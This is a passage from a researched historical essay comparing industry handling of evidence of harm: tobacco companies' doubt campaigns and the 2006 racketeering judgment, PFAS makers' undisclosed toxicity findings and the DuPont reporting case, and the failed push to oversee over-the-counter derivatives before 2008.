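The document is one company's proposal for putting arguments into cigarette advertisements, and it does not discuss the Council's grants. Its author also wrote that a controversy would allow the company to present "the real facts about smoking and health", and so may have believed the industry's case. But the proposal shows that, five years after the Surgeon General's report, someone at a major company regarded doubt as an aim of its publicity.

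In 1963 Addison Yeaman, then Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote privately that the company was in the business of selling nicotine, "an addictive drug". An internal British American Tobacco document described the aim of an international industry committee as "defensive research aimed at throwing up a smoke screen". Together with the Hill & Knowlton and Pepples memos, these documents are good evidence of a policy that lasted for decades and involved several companies.

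### Second-hand smoke

Evidence that smoke harmed people who had not chosen to smoke threatened the companies in a new way, because it gave governments a reason to ban smoking in offices, restaurants and aircraft. In 1978 the pollster Roper advised the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying body, that the long-run answer was to develop and publicise credible medical evidence that passive smoking was harmless.

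In 1981 the Japanese epidemiologist Takeshi Hirayama published a study that had followed 91,540 non-smoking wives for 14 years. Women whose husbands smoked at least 20 cigarettes a day died of lung cancer at about twice the rate of women married to non-smokers. The industry replied that some of these wives might have smoked without admitting it. Smokers tend to marry smokers, so cancers caused by a wife's hidden smoking would look like an effect of her husband's. The objection was reasonable, and researchers could test it by checking how many people who said they didn't smoke actually did.

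The companies paid for such a test in Japan but concealed how much they controlled it. The law firm Covington & Burling managed the project, and an industry scientist supervised the research. An industry consultant published the results in 1995 as sole author and acknowledged, in one line, money from tobacco companies. Eiji Yano, one of the Japanese researchers on the project, had not known about the paper. Yano still had the original data and reported in 2005 that the paper had left out data that did not support the industry's objection, and its conclusion changed when the full data were used.

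Philip Morris also acquired a laboratory in Germany in 1970. Bero describes how its coordinator, the Swedish professor Ragnar Rylander, sent findings to executives in the United States, who decided what to release. The executives did not publish experiments showing that smoke from the burning end of a cigarette was more toxic than the smoke a smoker inhales. The laboratory's published work included a study suggesting a link between green tea and lung cancer.

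In 1988 three companies founded the Center for Indoor Air Research. Like the Council, it awarded two kinds of grant. A scientific board reviewed one kind, and 70 per cent of those projects dealt with pollutants other than tobacco smoke. Tobacco executives approved the other kind, and almost two-thirds of those projects concerned second-hand smoke, though most measured people's exposure rather than their health. Six researchers funded by the center testified at government hearings, all in support of the industry's position. A congressional subcommittee found altered and fabricated data in one of the center's studies. Witnesses had cited that study to argue that good ventilation made smoking restrictions unnecessary.

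Tobacco's opponents were also accused of damaging the science. *Warning* (Phillips, 2007) describes an epidemiology journal's request for papers about political threats to the field. The journal expected complaints about industry or government, but every submission concerned anti-tobacco activists. One journal's submissions cannot show how common such pressure was. Barnes and Bero, however, measured the industry's side of the problem and found that ties to the tobacco industry predicted the conclusions of review articles on passive smoking.

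### "Sound science" and the cut-off at two

After the EPA classified second-hand smoke as a human carcinogen in 1992, Philip Morris began trying to influence the rules for judging evidence. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF, 2001) reported from internal documents that the company used public relations firms to help create The Advancement of Sound Science Coalition. The coalition looked like a grassroots group of scientists and policymakers, and drew in other industries and issues, which made Philip Morris's role harder to see.

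In Europe, Philip Morris promoted "good epidemiological practices", adapting a document that American chemical manufacturers had first drafted. Much of it sounded like ordinary good method, but the company's version included its rule against relative risks below two. *Constructing “Sound Science” and “Good Epidemiology”* (2001) concludes that the European standards would have made it impossible to find that second-hand smoke caused disease.

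A few wives who hid their smoking could raise the apparent risk in a study by 20 per cent, but they could hardly produce the fourteenfold difference that Doll and Hill found. Chance can also produce a small increase. In 1998 the International Agency for Research on Cancer published a large European study that found lung cancer risk 16 per cent higher in non-smokers married to smokers, and 17 per cent higher in those exposed at work. Neither increase was large enough to rule out chance by itself. Researchers usually deal with these problems by measuring the likely bias and combining many studies, whereas a fixed cut-off excludes the evidence however many studies agree.

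The harm done by the cut-off depends on how many people are exposed. Suppose that 4 million non-smokers in a country live or work with smokers, and that 2 in every 1,000 of them, or 8,000 people, would die of heart disease each year anyway. A relative risk of 1.3, Legg and colleagues' approximate figure for second-hand smoke, would add 2,400 deaths. Lung cancer is much rarer than heart disease in non-smokers. If it would otherwise kill 1 in 10,000 of them a year, a relative risk of 1.2 would add 80 deaths to an expected 400. Now suppose that 1,000 factory workers use a solvent that multiplies their risk of fatal heart disease by ten, raising their deaths from 2 a year to 20. Under the cut-off, a regulator could consider the evidence about the 18 extra deaths in the factory but would have to ignore the evidence about the other 2,480.

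A relative risk of two is a more sensible threshold in lawsuits. If the relative risk is *RR*, the share of cases among exposed people that would not have occurred without the exposure is (*RR* − 1)/*RR*. This share passes one half when *RR* passes two, which can help a court decide whether an exposure more likely than not caused one person's illness. At 1.3 the share is 23 per cent. A family would struggle to win a case on that evidence alone, but a regulator wants to know how many deaths a rule would prevent.

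Philip Morris did not get its European standard. British American Tobacco instead lobbied for compulsory risk and business impact assessments through the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank. The company's managers believed that strict rules on evidence could "remove the possibility" of smoking restrictions based on health risks. A 1997 change to the EU treaty required the European Commission to consult widely and minimise burdens on business, and the company privately called this change an important victory.

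In the United States, a 1998 law that the tobacco industry had quietly promoted let outsiders request the data behind federally funded studies. The Japanese study shows how useful open data can be for exposing mistakes. But the law did not cover industry-funded research, so companies could scrutinize the government's evidence without having to release their own data.

### How the files became public

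The first large set of internal papers came from a leak. Merrell Williams, who worked for a law firm representing Brown & Williamson, took thousands of pages. According to PBS's *Addison Yeaman Memo*, a sender using the name "Mr. Butts" sent copies to Stanton Glantz, a professor at UCSF. In July 1995 the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published a series of studies of these and related papers, including *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program*.

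Lawsuits then made far more documents public. The state of Minnesota and the insurer Blue Cross and Blue Shield settled with the companies in May 1998, and the settlement gave the public access to the documents the companies had handed over. The Master Settlement Agreement with 46 states followed in November. In *The Tobacco Industry Documents*, Hirschhorn counts six million documents and more than 35 million pages that became available that year. The settlements also closed the Council, the Tobacco Institute and the Center for Indoor Air Research.

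### The 2006 judgment

The federal government sued the companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law written to fight organised crime. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case for nine months without a jury. The evidence included nearly 14,000 exhibits, live testimony from 84 witnesses and written testimony from 162. On 17 August 2006 Kessler ruled that the companies had run a scheme to defraud smokers and potential smokers for more than fifty years. She found that they had lied about the effects of smoking and second-hand smoke, suppressed research and destroyed documents.

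The government lost on some points. The Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy* reported that Kessler found no proof that the companies had chosen not to sell less hazardous cigarettes. During the trial, an appeals court had also ruled out the most expensive remedies, including industry-funded programmes to help smokers quit.

An appeals court upheld most of the judgment in 2009. The companies' lawyer told the judges that the companies disagreed with the findings of fact but had not challenged any of them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2010. The findings are therefore much more reliable than a historian's reading of selected memos, since the companies had every chance and plenty of money to contest them.

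The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Remedial Order* barred the companies from re-creating the Council or the Center for Indoor Air Research. It also required them to keep their documents online until 2016, a deadline the court later extended to 2021. Companies could still withhold privileged documents and trade secrets, but they had to list each withheld document and state the grounds for any claim of privilege, so outsiders could at least see that something was missing and the reason the company gave. They also had to review their trade-secret claims every three years, because many secrets lose their commercial value over time.

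Kessler also ordered the companies to publish corrections about the health effects of smoking, addiction, "light" cigarettes, nicotine manipulation and second-hand smoke. After years of appeals, the corrections ran as newspaper and television advertisements in 2017 and 2018, according to the American Lung Association's *The Gavel that Unraveled the Tobacco Industry*.

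## PFAS chemicals, 1961 to 2026

Unlike cigarette companies, the makers of PFAS seldom had to argue against published studies, because for decades hardly anyone else studied the chemicals' effects on health.

PFAS stands for per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances. Under the usual definition, a PFAS has at least one carbon atom on which fluorine has replaced all the hydrogen. Lengefeld, Cordner and colleagues report in *The Alchemy of Anti-reflexivity* that almost 7 million compounds in a public database fit this definition, but that manufacturing data exist for only 6,598. Most of the history concerns two of these compounds, PFOA and PFOS. DuPont used PFOA, also called C8, to make Teflon at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia, and began buying it from 3M in 1951. 3M also made PFOS, an ingredient of firefighting foam and of its fabric protector Scotchgard.

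The bond between carbon and fluorine is one of the strongest in chemistry, so the main PFAS hardly break down in water, soil or the body. *Pediatric effects of forever chemicals may last for a long time* (Grandjean, 2026) gives half-lives in people of about three years for PFOA and five for PFOS. If someone takes in the same amount every day, the amount in the body levels off at the daily intake times the half-life in days, divided by 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2). For PFOA, this is more than four years' worth of intake, and a tenth of it would remain ten years after the last exposure. A chemical with a half-life of one day would level off at about a day and a half's worth, and less than 1 per cent would remain after a week. Delaying a warning therefore does more harm when a chemical is persistent.

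### What the companies knew, and when

Gaber and colleagues write that companies knew PFAS were toxic by 1970, forty years before the public health community did. The forty-year figure seems to compare results in animals with the first firm public evidence of harm to people, around 2011. A stricter measure of the delay matches each internal finding with the earliest outside source for the same information, or for the closest equivalent. The dates below come from Gaber and colleagues, Grandjean, his earlier *Delayed discovery, dissemination, and decisions on intervention in environmental health* (2018), and an EPA enforcement memo, Nakayama's *Consent Agreement and Proposed Final Order to Resolve DuPont's Alleged Failure* (2005).

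| Finding | Inside the company | Outside | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teflon dispersing agents enlarge rats' livers | DuPont, 1961 | 1980, first of a series of journal papers on PFOA in animals | 19 years |
| PFOA is "highly toxic when inhaled" | DuPont, 1970 | 1986, journal paper on inhalation | 16 years |
| Fluorinated compounds in workers' blood | 3M, late 1970s | 1980, journal paper | Under 5 years |
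| PFOA damages immune tissue in monkeys | 3M, 1978 | 2000, full report reaches the EPA | 22 years |
| PFOA in a newborn's umbilical cord blood | DuPont, 1981 | 2001, a lawyer sends papers to the EPA | 20 years |
| Two birth defects in eight workers' pregnancies | DuPont, 1981 | 2001, same papers | 20 years |
| PFOA in drinking water near the plant | DuPont, 1984 | 2000, notice to water customers | 16 years |
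| PFOS passes into goats' milk | 3M, 1993 | 2004, study of human milk | 11 years |

Some of these matches are inexact. The 1961 tests used chemical relatives of PFOA, and a journal article summarised some of the monkey results in 1980, so the 22-year delay applies only to the full report. In 3M's favour, its medical director published the finding about workers' blood fairly promptly, adding that the company had seen "no ill health effects attributable to the exposure". Most of the documents come from lawsuits, so the table cannot give an average delay for everything the companies learned.

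Officials did not always use documents that had become public. The monkey study had found damage to the bone marrow, spleen and lymph nodes. As Grandjean points out, anyone could have obtained it from the EPA after 2000, yet neither the agency's own 2009 health advisory nor the European Food Safety Authority's first opinion on these chemicals mentioned it.

The evidence on birth defects is disturbing but hard to interpret. In 1981 3M told DuPont that PFOA had caused eye defects in the offspring of rats. DuPont moved women away from the chemical and asked about recent pregnancies among its workers. Two of the eight babies had eye defects. About 3 per cent of American babies have a birth defect of some kind, and at that rate two or more babies in eight would have one by chance about one time in 45. The match with the rats makes coincidence less likely than that. Eight births are too few to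 show whether PFOA caused the defects, but they were a good reason for further study.

DuPont told its staff in April 1981 that it knew of "no evidence of birth defects caused by C-8 at DuPont". In Undark, Gaber and Woodruff date the internal record of the two births to the same month. The word "caused" may have made the statement defensible, but an employee reading it would probably not have guessed that there were any cases. A second rat study gave less worrying results, and the next year DuPont let women of child-bearing age return to the work.

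### Why silence was enough

Gaber and colleagues analysed 39 documents, dated 1961 to 2006, that the lawyer Robert Bilott had obtained by suing DuPont. They labelled each document with any of White and Bero's categories that fitted. Suppression of unfavourable research was the most common category, while funding of favourable research did not appear.

A company can dismiss a finding without hiding any data by changing what it counts as normal, as DuPont did with liver tests on its workers. In 1978 its physician found that the share of workers with raised liver enzymes was nearly four times as high near the Teflon process as among employees elsewhere. DuPont had two laboratories re-examine the tests. Their measurements followed the same trends, but the laboratories defined "normal" differently, and DuPont adopted the wider range. It then reported no conclusive evidence of a health problem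 related to the work. Widening the range reduces the number of people counted as abnormal in both groups, but it does not explain why the exposed workers had raised enzymes so much more often.

The companies' messages were more reassuring than the evidence in their files. A communications memo from 1980 compared PFOA's toxicity to that of table salt. In 2006 a DuPont vice-president asked the EPA to announce, "first thing tomorrow", that Teflon products were safe and that PFOA had no known effects on human health.

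Gaber and colleagues conclude that the companies relied more on "the production of silence" than on "the manufacture of doubt". For a long time the PFAS makers hardly needed to shape published research, but documents from outside this archive show that they did try, at least in later years. *Guideline levels for PFOA and PFOS in drinking water* cites industry papers describing a strategy to "command the science". In an internal 3M document quoted by Grandjean, the stated purpose of publishing was to show "no medical or scientific basis" for blaming 3M's products for ill health. Grandjean, who wrote an expert report for a lawsuit against 3M, also accuses its employees of cutting unwelcome results from a 2003 article on workers' health. A 3M author replied in a four-page letter, conceding no error, and the journal has not retracted the article.

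PFAS makers had little need to sow doubt while most of the evidence was in their own files. An outsider who wanted to study PFAS in the 1960s would have had to know which compound to look for and how to measure it. Donald Taves, an American researcher, reported in *Nature* in 1968 that human blood contained an organic form of fluorine, but he could not say exactly what it was or where it came from. Chemists had no reliable way to measure such compounds in tissue until the late 1970s. For chemicals already on sale, American law generally put the burden of proof on the government, so the makers could keep selling PFAS without winning any scientific argument.

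Local officials had little to rely on except what the company told them. In 2000, the water district in Lubeck, West Virginia, told its customers that their water contained PFOA and passed on DuPont's assurance that the company's own exposure guidelines protected their health.

### Kris Hansen's blood samples

The silence affected 3M's own scientists too. Kris Hansen, a chemist at the company, told her story to the reporter Sharon Lerner, who published it with ProPublica and *The New Yorker* in 2024. In 1997 an outside laboratory compared the blood of 3M workers with blood from the American Red Cross, which should have been clean, and found fluorinated chemicals in both. Hansen's manager asked her to find out whether the laboratory had made a mistake. She found PFOS in sample after sample. Colleagues suspected contaminated equipment, so she repeated the tests with different instruments and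 blood from other sources.

Hansen finally found blood without PFOS in stored samples taken from American military recruits around the time of the Korean War, before products containing the chemical were widespread. Patterson had likewise needed old ice for an unexposed comparison.

3M reported PFAS in blood-bank samples to the EPA in 1998, and in May 2000 announced that it would stop making PFOS and related chemicals. By Hansen's account, managers had by then narrowed her job, and colleagues had assured her that the amounts were harmless. She learned only much later that 3M scientists had identified PFOS in the general public's blood in the 1970s, about twenty years before the company told the EPA. Her account of the meetings depends largely on her memory, but company documents released through litigation support the earlier date. 3M says that its handling of PFAS changed as the science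 and society's expectations changed. When 3M, its supplier, withdrew, DuPont started making PFOA itself.

### The duty to report

Since 1977, section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act has required anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical in the United States to inform the EPA immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. The duty lasts until they report the information or know that the EPA has adequate information from elsewhere.

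The duty to report does not require proof of harm, so it is fairly demanding as written. But the company makes the initial decision on whether a finding qualifies, and the EPA cannot easily tell when a company has failed to report one. The section also does not require companies to look for risks, a gap that matters equally for reporting duties on AI developers.

DuPont's failure came to light through a lawsuit by the Tennants, a farming family, over waste from the plant. On 6 March 2001 their lawyer, Bilott, sent the EPA documents he had obtained in litigation against the company. They included the 1981 cord blood result, which showed that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her baby. Until then, the agency had seen such evidence only from laboratory animals. In 1997 it had asked DuPont for "known toxicological information" about PFOA under a waste permit, and DuPont had replied without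 mentioning the cord blood result.

The EPA filed its first complaint in July 2004. During negotiations DuPont handed over 41 boxes of documents, in which officials found three more studies the company should have reported. The case eventually covered eight violations. DuPont settled in December 2005, agreeing to pay $10.25 million, the largest administrative penalty the EPA had ever obtained, and to spend $6.25 million on environmental projects.

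Nakayama, the official in charge of enforcement, explained why the agency accepted so little. DuPont had withheld the cord-blood result for 7,204 days, and at the legal maximum of $25,000 a day, later $27,500, the fine for that violation alone could have reached $183.8 million. But if a judge had decided that the omission did not directly disrupt the EPA's work, the agency's penalty policy would have cut the fine to $6.1 million. Although long concealment should make a penalty larger, it also would have let DuPont argue that a five-year time limit excluded most or all of the claim.

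DuPont said the cord-blood result only confirmed what it had already reported in animals. According to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades*, the company said it had interpreted the rules differently from the EPA, and it admitted no liability. Its general counsel, quoted by CBS News, said DuPont could have fought the case for years but wanted to move on.

Gaber and colleagues put DuPont's revenue from PFOA at about $1 billion a year, so the whole $16.5 million package equalled six days of revenue. Profit is a better comparison, and if a tenth of the revenue was profit, the settlement cost DuPont about two months of profit after nearly twenty years of silence. The EPA received significantly more reports from other companies after it filed the complaint, so the case may have deterred some of them from staying silent, though perhaps more through publicity than through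 the size of the fine.

### The C8 Science Panel

A separate class action by people living near the plant produced the best early evidence about PFOA and human disease. A West Virginia court approved the residents' settlement with DuPont in February 2005. The two sides jointly chose three epidemiologists, the C8 Science Panel, and the settlement paid for new research, whereas lawyers often settle such cases by having each side's experts argue over existing studies. For each disease, the panel had to decide whether a connection with PFOA exposure among the residents was more likely than not. If it found such a "probable link", DuPont would have to pay for medical monitoring, up to $235 million according to *Pregnancy-Induced Hypertension "Probably Linked" to PFOA Contamination* (Holtcamp, 2012).

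In 2005 and 2006 the project enrolled 69,030 people who had lived or worked in six contaminated water districts. *Ulcerative Colitis and Perfluorooctanoic Acid (PFOA) in a Highly Exposed Population* reports that about 80 per cent of current residents took part. Participants gave blood and a medical history, and researchers later interviewed 32,712 adults again. The panel estimated people's past exposure and compared disease rates at higher and lower levels. It carried out 11 studies over five years.

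The C8 Science Panel found probable links with six conditions: kidney cancer, testicular cancer, ulcerative colitis, thyroid disease, pregnancy-induced hypertension and high cholesterol (Betts, 2014, *PFOA and High Cholesterol*). It found none with the other cancers it considered. Its *Probable Link Evaluation of Birth Defects* (2011) also found none with birth defects, so the two cases in 1981 may have been coincidence. DuPont should still have reported what it knew, because the duty to report depends on what the evidence suggests at the time.

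Some of the six findings have held up better than others. Boston, Keck and colleagues, who work at the consulting firm Roux, dispute the links with kidney cancer and thyroid disease in *The evolution of PFAS epidemiology* (2025). They have good support on thyroid disease, since former panel members themselves wrote in 2020 that the evidence had weakened.

Their case on kidney cancer is less convincing. In one of the panel's studies, the most exposed quarter of people had 1.43 times the kidney cancer risk of the least exposed, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.76 to 2.69. Boston and colleagues describe this as no increased risk, but the result is compatible with anything from a modest reduction to more than a doubling. A large American study in 2023 that found no association is better evidence for their view. The International Agency for Research on Cancer classified PFOA as a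 human carcinogen the same year, but called the human evidence on kidney cancer limited.

### Rules and lawsuits in late 2026

The permitted level of PFOA in drinking water has fallen by a factor of 37,500 since outsiders began to study it. In 2002 a team formed under a state order set a screening level of 150 parts per billion for the area around Washington Works, 150 times DuPont's internal guideline. EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements* lists later reductions to 0.5 parts per billion in 2006, 0.4 in 2009 and 0.07 in 2017. In April 2024 the EPA set the first national limits, including 0.004 parts per billion (4 parts per trillion) each for PFOA and PFOS.

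The EPA is reconsidering parts of the 2024 rule. The Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water* describes two proposals from 18 May 2026. One would keep the limits for PFOA and PFOS but give water systems two more years, until 2031, to meet them. The other would withdraw the limits on three other PFAS and on certain mixtures. *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026) reports that neither was final on 21 November.

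Lawsuits have cost the companies far more than the 2005 penalty. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, which DuPont had spun off to run its Teflon business, agreed to pay $670.7 million to settle more than 3,500 injury claims that followed from the panel's findings. 3M agreed in 2023 to pay at least $10.3 billion to American public water suppliers, without admitting liability. By April 2025 nearly 10,000 people had filed injury suits over firefighting foam in federal courts, where the reliability of the C8 panel's conclusions is again in dispute.

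## Financial derivatives, 1993 to 2014

Unlike the evidence of harm from PFAS, which its makers had in their own files, the evidence in the derivatives market was spread across the files of many firms, and nobody had put it together.

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate, a currency or the price of oil. In an interest rate swap, for example, a company might agree to pay a bank a fixed 5 per cent a year on $100 million and receive the market rate in return. If the market rate is 6 per cent, the bank owes the company the difference, $1 million. The $100 million, known as the notional amount, never changes hands. Companies use derivatives to protect themselves against price changes, and speculators use them to bet on those changes.

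Some derivatives trade on exchanges, where a clearing house stands between buyer and seller and records every position. In an over-the-counter trade, two parties negotiate privately and each sees only its own contracts. Suppose ten banks buy protection against mortgage losses from the same dealer, which would owe each of them $200 million if house prices fell. The dealer has $500 million of capital, so each bank expects it to pay. Only someone who had seen all ten contracts would know that the dealer could owe $2 billion.

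American regulators could not do this sum in the early 1990s. GAO's *Financial Derivatives* (1994), a report by the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, set out what the rules required of each kind of dealer that April:

| Dealer | Regular examinations | Minimum capital | Reports to regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | Yes | Yes | Quarterly totals, without individual counterparties |
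| Affiliates of securities firms | No | No | Quarterly totals, with counterparties only above a threshold |
| Affiliates of insurance companies | No | No | Only as part of the parent company's accounts |

The total notional value of derivatives contracts was a poor measure of their risk. Fourteen large American institutions had contracts with a notional value of $6.6 trillion at the end of 1992, but they stood to lose less than 2 per cent of that if the other parties failed to pay. Officials mainly lacked a record of who owed what to whom.

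### Two reports on the same market

In July 1993 the Group of Thirty, a private body of bankers, central bankers and academics, published a study of derivatives. The study was led by Dennis Weatherstone, chairman of J.P. Morgan, one of the largest derivatives dealers. Robert Mackay, a finance professor, was the project director. By the time Culp and Mackay's *Regulating Derivatives* appeared, he was also advising the board of the dealers' trade association. Members of the group denied having a vested interest in the outcome, according to American Banker's *Swaps Regulation Called Adequate*.

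The Group of Thirty had good access to the industry and drew on a confidential worldwide survey of dealers and users, described in FX Week's *Group Of Thirty Surveys Dealers, End-Users On Derivatives Use*. It concluded that derivatives did not appreciably worsen the risks to the financial system and that regulators did not need new powers. American Banker's *Rise in Derivatives Poses No Fundamental Risks to Market, Study Says* noted that only four of the group's 24 recommendations were for regulators, and that these four avoided some of the most disputed issues.

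GAO published its report ten months later. Its staff visited 15 major dealers, surveyed dealers, local governments and pension plans, and used bank examiners' findings. Seven banks accounted for more than 90 per cent of American banks' derivatives, and the big dealers traded heavily with each other. GAO therefore warned that the sudden failure of one could spread to the others and leave taxpayers to pay. It recommended federal regulation of every major dealer and a central database, open to all regulators, on how much each dealer's business depended on particular counterparties.

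GAO used the Group of Thirty's recommendations as a benchmark for sound management, and the group's own survey showed that dealers did not yet follow all of them. The two reports agreed on much but differed on whether anyone should make dealers comply. American Banker's *GAO's Calls for Federal Regulation of Derivatives Are Unfounded* reported that most large dealers called GAO's proposals unfounded, but a few wanted more oversight.

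Five years later, American Banker's *Landmark Derivatives Guide By Group of 30 Credited for Keeping Industry* quoted an official at the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, who still called the Group of Thirty's advice "a very solid template". The advice probably improved risk management. Its quality also made the industry's case against new rules more persuasive. A later trade-press article, *Landmark development*, reported that some people credited the study with "staving off draconian regulation".

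Regulators never built the central store of data. They told GAO that they shared information informally when they needed it, and that a useful central store would cost too much. Congress did not extend regulation to all the major dealers either. In its record of what became of its advice, GAO explained that a voluntary agreement with six securities firms had removed the urgency, "in the absence of any major market catastrophe".

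### Banks' own models

GAO had also asked for capital requirements that covered all the main risks of derivatives. Regulators responded partly by relying on the dealers' own calculations of risk. The usual measure was value at risk, the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a small share of days, such as one in a hundred. J.P. Morgan had helped to popularise the measure, and the Group of Thirty had recommended it.

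Suppose a bank has a $100 million position whose daily changes in value have a standard deviation, or volatility, of 1 per cent. If the changes follow a normal distribution, losses will exceed 2.33 standard deviations on 1 per cent of days. The 99 per cent one-day value at risk is therefore $100 million × 0.01 × 2.33, or about $2.3 million. The bank should lose more than this on two or three trading days a year, but value at risk does not measure how much more.

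The bank estimates volatility from past prices. If it uses a calm period in which prices moved half as much, the value at risk falls to about $1.2 million, although the position is the same.

In 1996 the Basel Committee, where central banks and supervisors agree on international banking standards, let banks use approved models of this kind to set their capital for market risk. A bank had to use at least a year of data, estimate the loss over ten days, and multiply the result by at least three. If the ten-day loss is the one-day loss times the square root of ten, the position above needs about $22 million of capital, or $11 million with data from the calm period. The bank thus largely calculated its own capital requirement, much as AI companies now assess the risks of their own models, and a lower estimate left it more money to trade with.

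Supervisors had sensible reasons for the change. Simple fixed charges could penalise a bank for holding two positions that offset each other, and the multiplier of three was meant to allow for errors. Supervisors also compared the models' estimates with actual results and raised the multiplier if losses exceeded the estimate too often. But a model based on data from a calm period passes this test until the calm ends. If volatility in the example returned to 1 per cent, losses would exceed the low estimate on about 12 per cent of days, so the tenth such loss would come after about four months, by which time the bank might already have lost the money.

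The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) took a similar approach. In 1998 its chairman, Arthur Levitt, described a plan to let some dealers use value at risk as a "laboratory" for wider rules, and in 2004 the SEC let the largest investment banks use their own models. After heavy losses on mortgage securities, the Swiss bank UBS told shareholders in 2008 that its risk figures had relied on five years of data from a period of fairly strong growth.

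### Seventy-five questions

In 1993 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) exempted most swaps from its rules, apart from bans on fraud and manipulation. Brooksley Born, a lawyer, became its chair in 1996. On 7 May 1998, under Born, the agency issued *Over-the-Counter Derivatives*, a "concept release", which asks the public for information before an agency decides whether to propose a rule.

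The CFTC asked 75 questions in the release, including how the market had changed, how much of the trading was speculation, whether traders could use swaps to manipulate commodity prices, and whether dealers should keep records and report to the agency. It said that it had "no preconceived result in mind" and that the existing exemptions remained in force. One commissioner dissented because she thought some topics might not apply to over-the-counter trading.

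At the time, the CFTC required no records or reports from these dealers. Five securities firms voluntarily sent it quarterly lists of their 20 largest exposures, with the counterparties' names removed. The agency therefore could not tell whether the five lists described 100 different counterparties or the same 20, each in debt to all five firms.

Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan and Levitt objected publicly on the day of the release. On 5 June they asked Congress to temporarily stop the CFTC from making new rules on swaps.

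Opponents of redefining swaps had a serious legal argument. Futures contracts were generally illegal outside an exchange unless the CFTC exempted them, and it had no power to exempt futures on certain securities. If swaps on those securities counted as futures, the losing party might be able to refuse to pay. Levitt (1998), in *Testimony of Chairman Arthur Levitt*, warned that such fears could seriously disrupt the market. According to the opening statement at a U.S. House of Representatives hearing that July, even "a simple hint" of a new definition could put the legality of swaps in doubt.

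The evidence of actual disruption was weak. Summers, in *Treasury Deputy Secretary Lawrence H. Summers Testimony Before the Senate Committee*, cited conversations with market participants and anecdotes, including one about a software company that was "said to have decided" to do its derivatives business in Britain. The anecdotes came largely from an industry that opposed the inquiry, though they may have been true. Born (1998), in *Testimony of Brooksley Born, Chairperson, Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, replied that her staff had been watching the market and had seen no adverse effects, and that a week earlier officials from the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the SEC had been unable to cite any evidence of disruption.

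Summers also said there was no clear evidence of a need for more regulation and put the burden of proof on those who wanted it. But he questioned whether the CFTC had the legal authority even to "raise questions about possible regulation". Together, these positions meant that the CFTC would have to prove a need for rules without asking the dealers for information.

That March, the President's Working Group on Financial Markets had declined to follow GAO's 1997 recommendation that regulators further study disputes over how dealers sold derivatives. The group, made up of Rubin, Greenspan, Levitt and Born, declined partly because it had no independent budget. Three months later, Rubin, Greenspan and Levitt proposed that the same group study the entire market. Born pointed out that this was a much larger task.

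### What the dealers said about the evidence

The dealers' trade bodies also disputed the CFTC's right to act. Some of their criticism was fair. The Securities Industry Association's *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Concept Release* (1998), a letter to the CFTC, examined the CFTC's claim that 58 per cent of 360 large losses had raised concerns about sales practices. Only 18 of these 209 losses involved over-the-counter derivatives, and one dealer accounted for half of the 18. The CFTC had omitted both facts. Several of the famous losses it cited had occurred on regulated exchanges or in ordinary bonds.

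The association made a weaker argument when it wrote that "no systemic effects from these losses have been observed". This was probably true, but regulators could not see how firms' positions were connected, so they would have had difficulty noticing a risk building up.

The letter is dated 13 October 1998, the last day for comments after the CFTC had extended the deadline twice (CFTC 1998). Three weeks earlier, 14 banks and securities firms had put $3.6 billion into Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund close to collapse, in a rescue organised by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The association argued that the fund had borrowed most of its money by means other than derivatives and lost most of it on securities. But the fund held derivatives with a notional value of more than $1 trillion, and its lenders did not know how much it had at stake with other firms.

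### The freeze and the 2000 Act

In July 1998, Born promised not to propose new rules before Congress returned in 1999. Congress still passed a temporary ban on new rules that October, which lasted until the end of March 1999. Born left the agency in June 1999.

The chairmen of the two agriculture committees in Congress had meanwhile asked the Working Group for a study. Richard Lugar, one of the two, told a U.S. Senate hearing that the hedge fund's near collapse, Russia's debt default and the CFTC's release had prompted the request. The Working Group, which now included Born's successor, reported in November 1999. It unanimously recommended that Congress exclude most swaps between sophisticated parties from the Commodity Exchange Act, partly because it had found no compelling evidence of problems. The report mainly analysed what the law should cover and did not supply the missing information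 on who owed what to whom.

By June 2000 the CFTC itself was proposing a broader exemption, in *Exemption for Bilateral Transactions* (2000). In December Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which put most over-the-counter derivatives outside the authority of both the CFTC and the SEC, except for some powers against fraud. Even before the act, no agency had exercised comprehensive oversight of the market since it grew up in the 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act of 2000*.

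The notional value of over-the-counter derivatives worldwide rose from about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in June 2008. That summer, with oil prices at a record, politicians asked whether speculators were to blame. The CFTC had to send swap dealers a special demand for information to find out what they were doing, according to its *Concept Release on Whether To Eliminate the Bona Fide Hedge Exemption* (2009). Born had asked in 1998 whether dealers should report regularly. If they had started reporting then, the agency would have had years of data.

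### What the crisis inquiry concluded

Congress set up the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission to investigate the crash of 2008. In January 2011 six of its ten members, all appointed by Democrats, concluded that over-the-counter derivatives had "contributed significantly" to the crisis, and called the 2000 Act a key turning point. Credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, had helped banks sell risky mortgage securities. The insurer AIG had sold this protection on a huge scale without setting aside enough capital, and the government committed more than $180 billion to rescue it. Uncertainty about millions of other contracts between large firms added to the panic.

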